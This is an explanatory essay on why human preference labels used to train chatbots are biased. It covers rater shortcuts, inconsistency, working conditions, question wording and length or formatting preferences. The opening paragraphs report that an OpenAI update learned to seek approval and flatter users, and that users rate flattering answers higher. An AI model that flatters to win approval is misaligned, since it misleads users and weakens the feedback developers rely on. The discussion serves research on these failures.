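Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. The trials with users measured thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so these trials were poorly suited to revealing that it had learned to seek approval. None of OpenAI's checks before release tested for sycophancy.

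Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied users' reactions more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (circulated in 2025, published in *Science* in 2026). They found that users rated flattering answers higher, despite the harms named in the title. A user who rates such an answer highly may be accurately reporting that they liked it. But a developer can't tell from the rating whether the user liked being agreed with or would have rated the same opinion highly in an answer to somebody else.

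## Why do raters answer an easier question than the one they were asked?

In the planet example, the rater had to say which answer was correct and voted for the one that sounded surer. This could have happened in two ways. The rater may have decided that looking up the answer wasn't worth the trouble, and guessed. Or the rater may have felt sure that Mercury was right, without noticing that the feeling came from the answer's tone. Survey researchers call the first satisficing, and psychologists call the second attribute substitution. Paying raters to take more care should reduce satisficing but may do little about attribute substitution.

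### Attribute substitution

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) traces many errors of judgment to a single process. A person who has to judge one attribute of something (the target attribute) instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute) and gives the result as their answer. For example, someone asked to estimate how many long-distance relationships end within a year may instead consider how easily they can recall some that did.

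Substitution requires three conditions, all of which the planet question meets:

1. The target attribute is hard to assess. The rater can't tell from reading an answer whether it is correct.
2. A related attribute comes to mind at once. The rater can hear immediately how sure each answer sounds, and people who sound sure are often right.
3. The rater's deliberate reasoning doesn't catch the swap. Kahneman thinks this kind of monitoring is usually lax, so people know perfectly well what the question was and simply don't notice that they have answered another one.

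Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea with a sketch of Tom W., an imaginary graduate student who loves order, makes corny puns and has little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The sketch fitted the smaller fields best, and the researchers told the third group that it came from dubious tests Tom took in high school, so this group should have relied mainly on field size. Instead, their average ranking correlated 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance.

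The same design would work for preference labels. One group would rank responses by correctness, another would rank the same responses by how confident they sound, and the researchers would know which were correct. If raters substitute confidence for correctness, the two groups' rankings should match even when the confident responses are wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with assertiveness, but an overall score covers much more than correctness, so their finding doesn't test for this substitution.

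Kahneman considers the objection that people in these experiments understood the question differently. He accepts this for a question about which basketball team will probably win, since people can reasonably take it to mean which team is stronger. But he doubts that graduate students think "probable" means "similar". His reply holds for "correct", since hardly anyone thinks it means "sounds sure". It holds less well for "helpful", because a rater who takes that to mean "detailed" may be answering the question as they understood it.

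Heuristic attributes are often good cues. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a useful guide to distance, but on a hazy day it makes mountains seem farther away than they are. Observers know about the haze and could allow for it, but mostly they don't. Raters may likewise know that chatbots sound sure of nearly everything and still be swayed by a confident tone.

People can also answer from a feeling instead of judging the attribute they were asked about. In one study Kahneman describes, people ranked 37 public causes almost identically whether they were asked about a cause's importance, their willingness to donate, their political support or the moral satisfaction of contributing. He suggests that all four answers expressed the same feeling about the cause. If he is right, raters who score accuracy, helpfulness and tone separately may be recording one overall impression three times,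 as Hosking and colleagues suspected their own raters did.

### Satisficing

Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that some people satisfice, giving a merely satisfactory answer when a good one would take a lot of effort. In weak satisficing, they look for relevant information incompletely or with a bias, while in strong satisficing they don't look for any.

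Suppose a rater has to compare two summaries of a long report. A weakly satisficing rater reads both summaries, checks the first claim in each against the report, and chooses on that basis. A strongly satisficing rater picks the longer one, always picks the one on the left, or pastes both into a chatbot and submits its answer. In the last case, the label records the chatbot's preference.

Krosnick's theory predicts that people satisfice more when the task is difficult, and less when they are more able or more motivated. *Satisficing*, an early report using the General Social Survey of American adults, supports only part of this. People with less cognitive sophistication satisficed more, but people who cared little about a question's topic did not. But interest is only one source of motivation. Paid raters have others, such as a bonus for accuracy or the fear of losing their job, but a rater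 who earns a fixed amount per comparison also has a reason to hurry.

### Telling the two apart

Neither theory concerns preference labels specifically, but both have implications for what would happen if developers changed the task.

| Change to the task | If raters satisfice | If raters substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for correct votes | Fewer wrong votes | Little change, unless raters start to doubt their first impression |
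| More time | Fewer wrong votes, if raters have a reason to use it | Little change, because the impression already feels like an answer |
| Having to defend the vote to a reviewer | Fewer wrong votes | Possibly just better arguments for the same vote |
| The relevant passage shown beside the responses | Fewer wrong votes | Fewer wrong votes, because correctness is easier to assess |

The first three rows distinguish the theories only roughly. Kahneman says that people who notice a substitution correct their answer or abandon it, and a bonus or a reviewer might lead some raters to examine their reasoning more carefully.

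Some experiments on hard-to-check answers provide indirect evidence. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong answers about long passages, even though they earned more for correct verdicts and used all the time they had. Lack of effort doesn't explain this well, but neither does substitution alone, because the raters had only three minutes for a passage that takes fifteen to read. The experiment had no comparison group without the bonus, so it can't show how much the bonus helped.

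Raters' confidence may be more informative, because a rater who knowingly takes a shortcut should be less sure of the result. Unaided participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had low confidence, which suggests that they knew they were guessing. Participants who had help, such as a model's explanation, showed misplaced confidence, as substitution would predict. But a fluent, mistaken explanation can also persuade someone who is trying hard to judge whether it is true.

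Either theory could explain why overall scores tracked errors more closely after raters used Hosking and colleagues' checklist. The checklist may have made raters do work they would otherwise have skipped, or it may have brought errors to mind so that the overall impression was no longer the easiest thing to judge. To distinguish between the theories, researchers could vary pay and the checklist independently and record how confident raters were in each vote.

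### When there is no settled preference to report

Both theories assume that the rater could have given a better answer. That is true of the planet question, which has a correct answer whatever the rater thinks. It is less clear when the rater has to decide whether a chatbot's reply to "Hello" deserves 60 points or 80.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two older ideas. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. He concluded that many had no stable opinion to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". Even sophisticated people may have no opinion on a question they have never considered.

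The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whichever considerations are on their mind at the time. For example, people sometimes choose option A over option B but score B higher when rating them separately. A constructed preference contains some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about. But the person may think of different considerations on another occasion or in another format, and so give a different answer.

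Ghafouri and colleagues turned these ideas into a classification of labels and applied it to PRISM, in which participants scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where a participant's scores for the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of response | Cases | Example, with the scores one person gave | Suggested treatment |
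|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

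The researchers couldn't observe what participants were thinking, so they inferred the type mostly from the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. But some of these conflicts may have arisen because PRISM participants often scored several models' responses side by side. A polite greeting might deserve 100 next to a rude one and 50 next to a warmer one. The 44 cases also can't be turned into a rate, because the paper doesn't report how many repeated responses received consistent scores.

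### Checking raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers run four tests, each of which changes something that shouldn't affect a stable preference. In their scheme, an answer that changes when the rater sees the same item again later suggests a non-attitude. A change when the item is reworded suggests a constructed preference, and a change when the order of the responses is reversed suggests satisficing. Inconsistent answers to different items that involve the same value may mean that the rater has no coherent position or that their values are still unsettled.

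For the first test, let $X_{\text{rep}}$ be the set of items that rater $a$ judged twice, and let $r_a(x,t_1)$ and $r_a(x,t_2)$ be the two answers to item $x$. The rater's consistency over time is the share of these items on which the answers match:

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,t_1)=r_a(x,t_2)\big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. For scores out of 100, the researchers count answers within 15 points as a match. A rater who flips a coin to choose between two responses has a consistency of about 0.5, but so does a careful rater who finds the two equally good and has to pick one.

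The researchers suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. This adds only about 5% to the cost in their example, but it gives just a rough measure of each rater's consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score 65% or 95%.

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues counted a conflict whenever one person had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, they report 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (20%), but they also report that the typical participant's own rate was 56%. In an appendix, they count 24,138 conflicts among 43,933 pairs (55%) at the same similarity threshold. They don't reconcile these counts. The larger one may include scores that a participant gave to different models' answers to the same prompt, where a 15-point gap is just a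 preference for one answer. Of the 136 conflicts, only 65 involved identical responses.

In the researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests, not responses, from 0 to 100. Among seven pairs of similar requests, the researchers found that 240 of 673 pairs of scores conflicted (36%). But they judged that the requests in four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the rater correctly gave the more harmful request the higher score.

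The other three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent, provide better evidence. The two scores in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The rate ranged from 5% for two questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. The reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Individual carelessness wouldn't produce such a large gap between averages, so many raters probably reacted to the wording in the same way or thought the requests really did differ.

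### Does filtering also remove legitimate views?

If some raters are unreliable, developers could leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this with PluriHarms, but used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]},$$

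where $\text{Var}_{a,t}$ is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme, and the denominator is the average variance of equally large random groups of the same rater's scores. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

This measure compares scores for different requests, so it doesn't test whether a rater would give the same answer twice. Suppose one rater looks only at the topic and gives every request about weapons 90 and every request about finance 10. Their ratio is 0, the best possible. Another rater reads each request and, in both themes, gives scores from 10 for harmless requests to 90 for dangerous ones. Their scores vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, so their ratio is close to 1 and they look as though they have no preferences. The filter could therefore keep a satisficing rater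 and remove a careful one.

The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and ratios had a correlation of −0.65 with average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments make the pooled ratings too permissive. But a person who considers most questions about drugs harmless and a few dangerous would also have a lower average and more variation within the theme. That person's low ratings and high ratio would reflect a legitimate view, and removing their ratings would make the pooled ratings stricter without making them more accurate. Without an independent standard of harm, we can't tell which interpretation is right.

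The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts for this analysis, but the two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150, apparently the number of prompts in PluriHarms. If the published figure comes from this sum, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of labels. Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some close decisions, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

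The researchers checked whether the filter would affect some groups more than others. Among 97 raters, characteristics such as race, age, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in ratios. That is reassuring about demographic bias, though people with the same demographics can still hold different views of harm. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

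A filter based on repeated items would avoid the problem with themes, but it would still keep a rater who always picks the longer response. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* (Hamby and Taylor, 2016) compared university students with paid web respondents and found that satisficing makes both measures look better than they should. Developers who select raters for consistency alone may therefore get more satisficing.

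### Working conditions and the rater's state

Tired or distressed raters may also judge differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises public reporting on low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, and pressure to keep working while distressed in large-scale annotation work. Most of this evidence concerns content moderators and people who label unsafe text. Direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses is limited, although the same contracting firms are often involved in both kinds of work.

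By Krosnick's theory, such conditions should increase satisficing because they lower motivation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose something more specific. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If $p_0$ is the usual probability that raters choose such a response, $f$ the share of votes cast under strain, and $\delta$ the change in probability that strain causes, the overall probability is

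$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

Suppose raters cast 20% of their votes under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular response. If that response would otherwise have won 50% of its comparisons, it now wins 53%, and collecting more votes under the same conditions does not remove the bias. Developers also learn less from each extra vote if raters who share an employer and a schedule react alike. A thousand raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference labelling.

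Developers who keep timestamps and rater identities could test for fatigue with votes they already collect. If they show comparisons in random order, early and late ones will be equally difficult on average. A growing preference for longer or more confident responses during a session would then suggest that tired raters rely more on surface cues. If developers also randomize which response appears first, they can check whether raters favour the first or second position, and whether they do so more when tired.

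*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data. The prediction most directly about raters is that their preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, and only developers have the records to test it. The planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. It would not observe how human raters' working conditions affect labels, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that showing a causal effect would require records of individual raters or experiments that vary their working conditions.

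## How much do the wording and format of the question change what is measured?

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question change the answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation Sensitivity* that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. Which response is better is usually at least partly a matter of opinion.

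### Three sets of instructions

When Anthropic's researchers collected HH-RLHF in 2022, they largely let crowd workers "use their own intuitions" about what helpfulness and harmfulness mean, according to their explanation quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hoped that varied data would serve them as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Each label therefore measures whatever that rater takes helpfulness to be.

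OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters more guidance, but that guidance put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for a leaflet claiming that a herbal tea cures flu, a rater has reason to choose the persuasive leaflet under the training priority but should choose a response that corrects the claim under the evaluation priority. A policy could therefore do what its training labels rewarded and score lower in the evaluation, even if no rater made a mistake. Buyl and colleagues add that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, which acts as another, unwritten instruction.

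Nvidia's researchers gave much more detailed guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters first score each response on five scales, then choose between the two, giving priority to these qualities in order:

1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness, especially following instructions and factual accuracy
3. coherence and clarity, including formatting that makes a response more readable
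4. length
5. complexity of language

Raters weigh mistakes by importance rather than number. In one of Nvidia's examples, a response that names the right winner of a football tournament but gets the date and city wrong beats one that gets only the winner wrong. Length and complexity should normally affect the choice only when everything else is tied. A response that is too technical for its reader loses marks for clarity, and one padded with irrelevant detail loses marks for coherence.

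Raters can't record a tie, so Nvidia tells those who find two responses equally good to slightly prefer the shorter one. If they follow this rule, a reward model trained on their votes will learn a mild preference for brevity, as Nvidia intended. But clarity comes before length, so the rule doesn't settle every choice between a short answer and a long one. In Lambert's example, one answer is "Paris." and the other adds some history and the Eiffel Tower. A rater should choose the short answer if the additions seem irrelevant and the long one if they seem like helpful context.

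Nvidia also treats formatting as part of quality. Raters may call one response "much better" than the other, the strongest verdict available, if the two have major differences in readability and formatting. They give the same verdict when one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Some of the preference for headings and lists in these labels therefore comes from the instructions raters were given.

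Raters whose guidelines put accuracy first still have to work out which response is accurate, though Nvidia lets its raters search the web.

Comparing these datasets can't show how much the wording matters, because they also differ in their raters, prompts and responses. The same problem affects comparisons within *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters of code were told to check whether it had enough comments, and 38% of their brief justifications mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes this difference to the instruction, but the code raters were also different people and judged longer responses. Verdicts also differed between contracting companies. Raters from one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another gave verdicts clustered around a tie. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the second company's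 prompts may have been easier.

### What broad principles leave to the rater

More specific instructions still leave room for judgment when they conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. One rater may prefer a list of possible illnesses, another a referral to a doctor, and a third a suggestion to relax and sleep. Each can defend their choice with a principle the others also accept.

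To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which response in a pair, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either no principle favoured either response, or there was what they call a consensus, in which at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other.

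Raters voted against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these votes arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters never saw the 21 principles and so couldn't have been applying them badly. A consensus may also mean that one principle favors a response and the other 20 are neutral, and GPT-4o decides what each principle implies. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases, but it was agreeing with its own judgments. In HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The human figures show how far labels can depart from a plausible list of principles that nobody gave the raters.

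PKU-SafeRLHF provides more direct evidence about the effect of the question, because it has separate labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and which is better in general. From each set of labels, Buyl and colleagues inferred how raters ranked the principles when they conflicted. The ranking from the general labels ordered about 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and about 32% differently from the safety ranking. "Better" therefore seems to have meant something closer to "more helpful" than to "safer", though the difference between the two figures is small enough, given their margins of error, that it could be chance.

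### Asking about outcomes or decisions

To isolate the effect of a question, researchers need to know what raters value and keep it constant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple game instead of language-model responses. Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. In the researchers' simplified illustration, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. After learning the scoring rules, participants compared pairs of short paths. They all had the same aim, to maximise the score, but there were still two reasonable ways to judge a path.

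The first is its partial return, the points collected along the way. The second is its regret, the number of points lost through bad decisions. If nothing in the game is left to chance, the regret of a path $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for move $t$, the sum of these rewards is the partial return, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest score a player can still earn from square $s$.

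Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, and the only coin lies three moves in the opposite direction. One path goes to the coin, and the other goes three moves towards the goal.

| Path | Partial return | Best final score still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves to the coin | −2 | 39 | 5 |
| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | 44 | 0 |

The coin path has collected more points so far, but it was a bad decision. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose it 73% of the time when they judge by partial return and less than 1% when they judge by regret. A developer who assumes the wrong criterion will misread the labels even if every rater is careful. Neither criterion is wrong in itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that winning a lottery is better than losing it, which partial return captures, but that buying the ticket was still a poor decision,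 which regret captures.

The researchers tried three ways of moving participants towards one measure or the other. The first was to display each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, both displays shifted the labels significantly towards the displayed measure. This intervention is a proof of concept, because developers who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward they were trying to learn.

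In the second intervention, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the measures and apply it. With ten people per group, this also worked for both measures when the training and the labelling used the same game. Part of the effect may come from wording, because the researchers also matched the labelling question to the training. When participants trained on the delivery game and then labelled paths for a spaceship with different scoring rules, training in partial return still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired them. Untrained participants also already judged largely by regret, so training had less room to change their answers.

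Finally, the researchers changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved labels towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decisions moved them slightly towards regret, but this could be due to chance. Only nine people labelled paths in each group and the test compared individual labels, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced the result.

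Wording also had an unintended effect. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get participants to consider where a path ended up as well as the points it earned. The question didn't move the labels significantly towards that measure, but it did move them significantly towards regret. Developers therefore can't assume that a question measures what its wording suggests to them.

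These experiments are not evidence about language-model data. Most preference labels there concern a single response, and for these, partial return and regret differ little. The difference may matter more when raters judge an AI agent's work over many steps, where a reckless action can happen to succeed.

### Scores and choices

Developers also have to decide whether raters should score each response or choose between two. Developers can then convert scores into choices. If both formats measure the same quality, the response with the higher score should also win the direct comparison.

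Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two rating formats using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Raters scored individual responses from 1 to 7, and separately compared responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of 500 pairs. They favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs, and in the other 45% one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were more common with scores, perhaps because raters gave about 80% of responses more than 4 out of 7, leaving little room to separate two decent answers.

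Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats. Two of 33 graduate students in computer science judged each of 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for "quality" and, at another time, chose between the two responses or declared no preference. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in both tasks, so they tested the format and not the wording. The table compares their results with those of Bansal and colleagues.

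| Comparison | Same verdict | One verdict is a tie | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: scores and choices | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: one rater's scores and choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two raters' scores | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two raters' choices | 59% | 22% | 19% |

People reversed their own verdicts about 12% of the time when the format changed, and verdicts differed slightly more often between two people using the same format. Choices weren't clearly more reliable than scores, although developers often prefer choices because they consider them more reliable.

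Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but their data can't establish this because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes give different scores to an identical response, so some of these reversals would probably have happened without a change of format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people who made the same comparisons, giving half credit when only one verdict was a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between their two formats is about 63%, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the inconsistency between formats.

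Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether some pairs are hard to judge whatever the format. If so, raters should disagree about the same pairs in both formats. Only about a quarter of the most disputed pairs were the same in both, and disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement in the other. They infer that difficulty depends more on the task than on the responses. But each pair had only two raters, so whether they disagreed was partly luck, and the overlap would be low even if some pairs were harder than others.

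Neither format clearly favours a particular quality. Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which raters scored the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. In another case, raters chose a response for its density after others had marked it down for being dense. Neither format favoured longer responses in their data, but they capped responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

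The format did matter when they compared finished systems. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people chose between these responses and those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% (5.3 points) with the reward model trained on scores, and to 45.1% (11.2 points) with the one trained on choices. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 5 points with the model trained on scores and 4.3 with the one trained on choices. A developer who evaluated only by choices would have favored training on choices, even though scoring the responses would have shown almost no difference between the two reward models.

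### The same items on different screens

The layout of the screen can change labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues had 917 people judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels in each layout, apart from a few labels that were lost.

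| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

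Raters found the least hate speech and offensive language when they answered on a single screen, where they could tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Asking about hate speech in a separate first round raised the share labeled as hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%. Raters also tended to find more of whichever category they looked for first, and the researchers suggest that they were tired by the second round.

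These differences carried over into models. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. The average of their accuracy on offensive tweets and their accuracy on inoffensive tweets was 77.2% for the single-screen layout, compared with 79.2–80.2% for the others. The lower score doesn't show that the single-screen labels are worse, because nobody knows which labels are right.

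Raters in the experiment made yes-or-no judgments of tweets rather than comparing responses, but developers who collect preference labels make similar decisions about layout. For example, Nvidia's raters score correctness, clarity and length before choosing between responses, and a different order might lead them to notice different things.

### A direct test of the guidelines

None of these experiments randomly assigned different guidelines to people comparing language-model responses. Researchers could do this by showing every rater the same pairs on the same screen and varying only the instructions. One group would choose the more "helpful" response without being given a definition, as in Anthropic's early work. Others would be told to put either helpfulness or truthfulness first. Two more would use Nvidia's ordered list, one with and one without the rule that the shorter response wins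 a tie.

The pairs should combine long and short responses with correct and incorrect ones, so that the two features vary independently. For each guideline $g$, the researchers could then fit

$$P_g(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha_g + \kappa_g\,c + \lambda_g\,\ell),$$

where $c$ is 1 if only response A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ does the same for which response is longer. The weight $\kappa_g$ measures how strongly correctness affects votes under that guideline, $\lambda_g$ does so for length, and $\alpha_g$ captures any preference for the first position. If the wording changes what the labels measure, these weights will differ between groups. Raters should also judge some pairs twice under the same guideline, to show how often they change their minds without any change in the instructions.

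If raters choose the longer response 60% of the time under one guideline and 50% under another, researchers need about 390 independent votes per guideline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Tests of guideline wording should include both easy and hard questions. If putting truthfulness first makes raters give more weight to correctness only when they can check the answers, the guidelines have changed what raters look for without making them better at judging correctness. If it also makes raters give less weight to length when they can't check the answers, the wording has reduced their reliance on a surface cue, even though they still don't know which answer is right.

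## When is a liking for length, format or warmth a bias, and when is it a real preference?

Guidelines that make raters give less weight to length improve the labels only if length was misleading them. A rater who prefers a longer answer may want the extra detail, and one who prefers headings may find that they make an answer easier to read. If so, a developer who corrects for these preferences makes the model worse for the people who use it.

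### The case for style

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, Lambert responds to critics who used to dismiss RLHF as mere style transfer. He argues that style is bound up with information and that people value it for itself, which is why an author can write a new bestseller by retelling known stories. He gives the example of Llama 3, whose chat versions did extremely well in Arena's public votes. The accepted explanation is that they were more succinct, clever and fun than other models of the time. If training makes a model more fun to use, Lambert counts that as value to users, whatever the benchmark scores.

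Lambert uses "chattiness" to describe long responses, heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists. To illustrate it, he asks two versions of Tülu 3, an open model, what RLHF is. The version without preference training answers in four paragraphs of prose. The preference-trained version gives similar information at greater length, with bold headings and numbered lists. A reader looking for one particular drawback of RLHF would probably find it faster in the lists, but a reader who wanted a brief explanation would have more to read.

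He writes that many developers made their models too chatty, and that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He thinks Starling Beta, a model from 2024, got the balance right. Further training lengthened its responses and moved it up ten places on Arena, and he concludes that the added length helped the raters. But Arena's ranking also comes from visitors' votes, so the model could have risen even if the added length only made its responses look more thorough.

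Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, provide better evidence that some of the liking is real. They analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, whose participants had said beforehand how much they valued qualities such as factuality and fluency. Participants had not been asked about length, but among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, the largest effect of any feature the researchers measured. Lists and headings added 1.9 points.

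Some participants also wrote comments asking for shorter or longer responses. Those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight when rating in other conversations. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. People who say they want brevity and then rate accordingly plausibly have a real preference. Participants also had stable differences in how much weight they gave length. If those differences follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about 9% of participants give longer responses lower ratings.

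The same data are also consistent with bias. Participants perceived longer responses as more "factual and informative", which the survey treated as a single item. Longer answers often contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argued, but that information isn't necessarily true. Raters who take detail as a sign of accuracy can therefore be mistaken in a way that raters who simply like detail can't.

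### Three roles for raters

Whether a vote is a mistake also depends on what raters are there to do, which developers rarely state. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Developers should choose raters who think as they do, and they can overrule any vote they disagree with.
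- Evidence: raters tell the designers something they don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, which calls for expertise. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive, which usually calls for a representative group.
- Authority: raters decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, and not because they are better at finding a right answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor has no such standing, and the designers must have agreed to accept the group's decisions.

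Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day. One response is "Jupiter, at just under ten hours." The other opens with "What a great question!", gives the same answer, and adds a correct list of the other planets' day lengths. The designers want a plain, brief chatbot, but a rater picks the friendly response.

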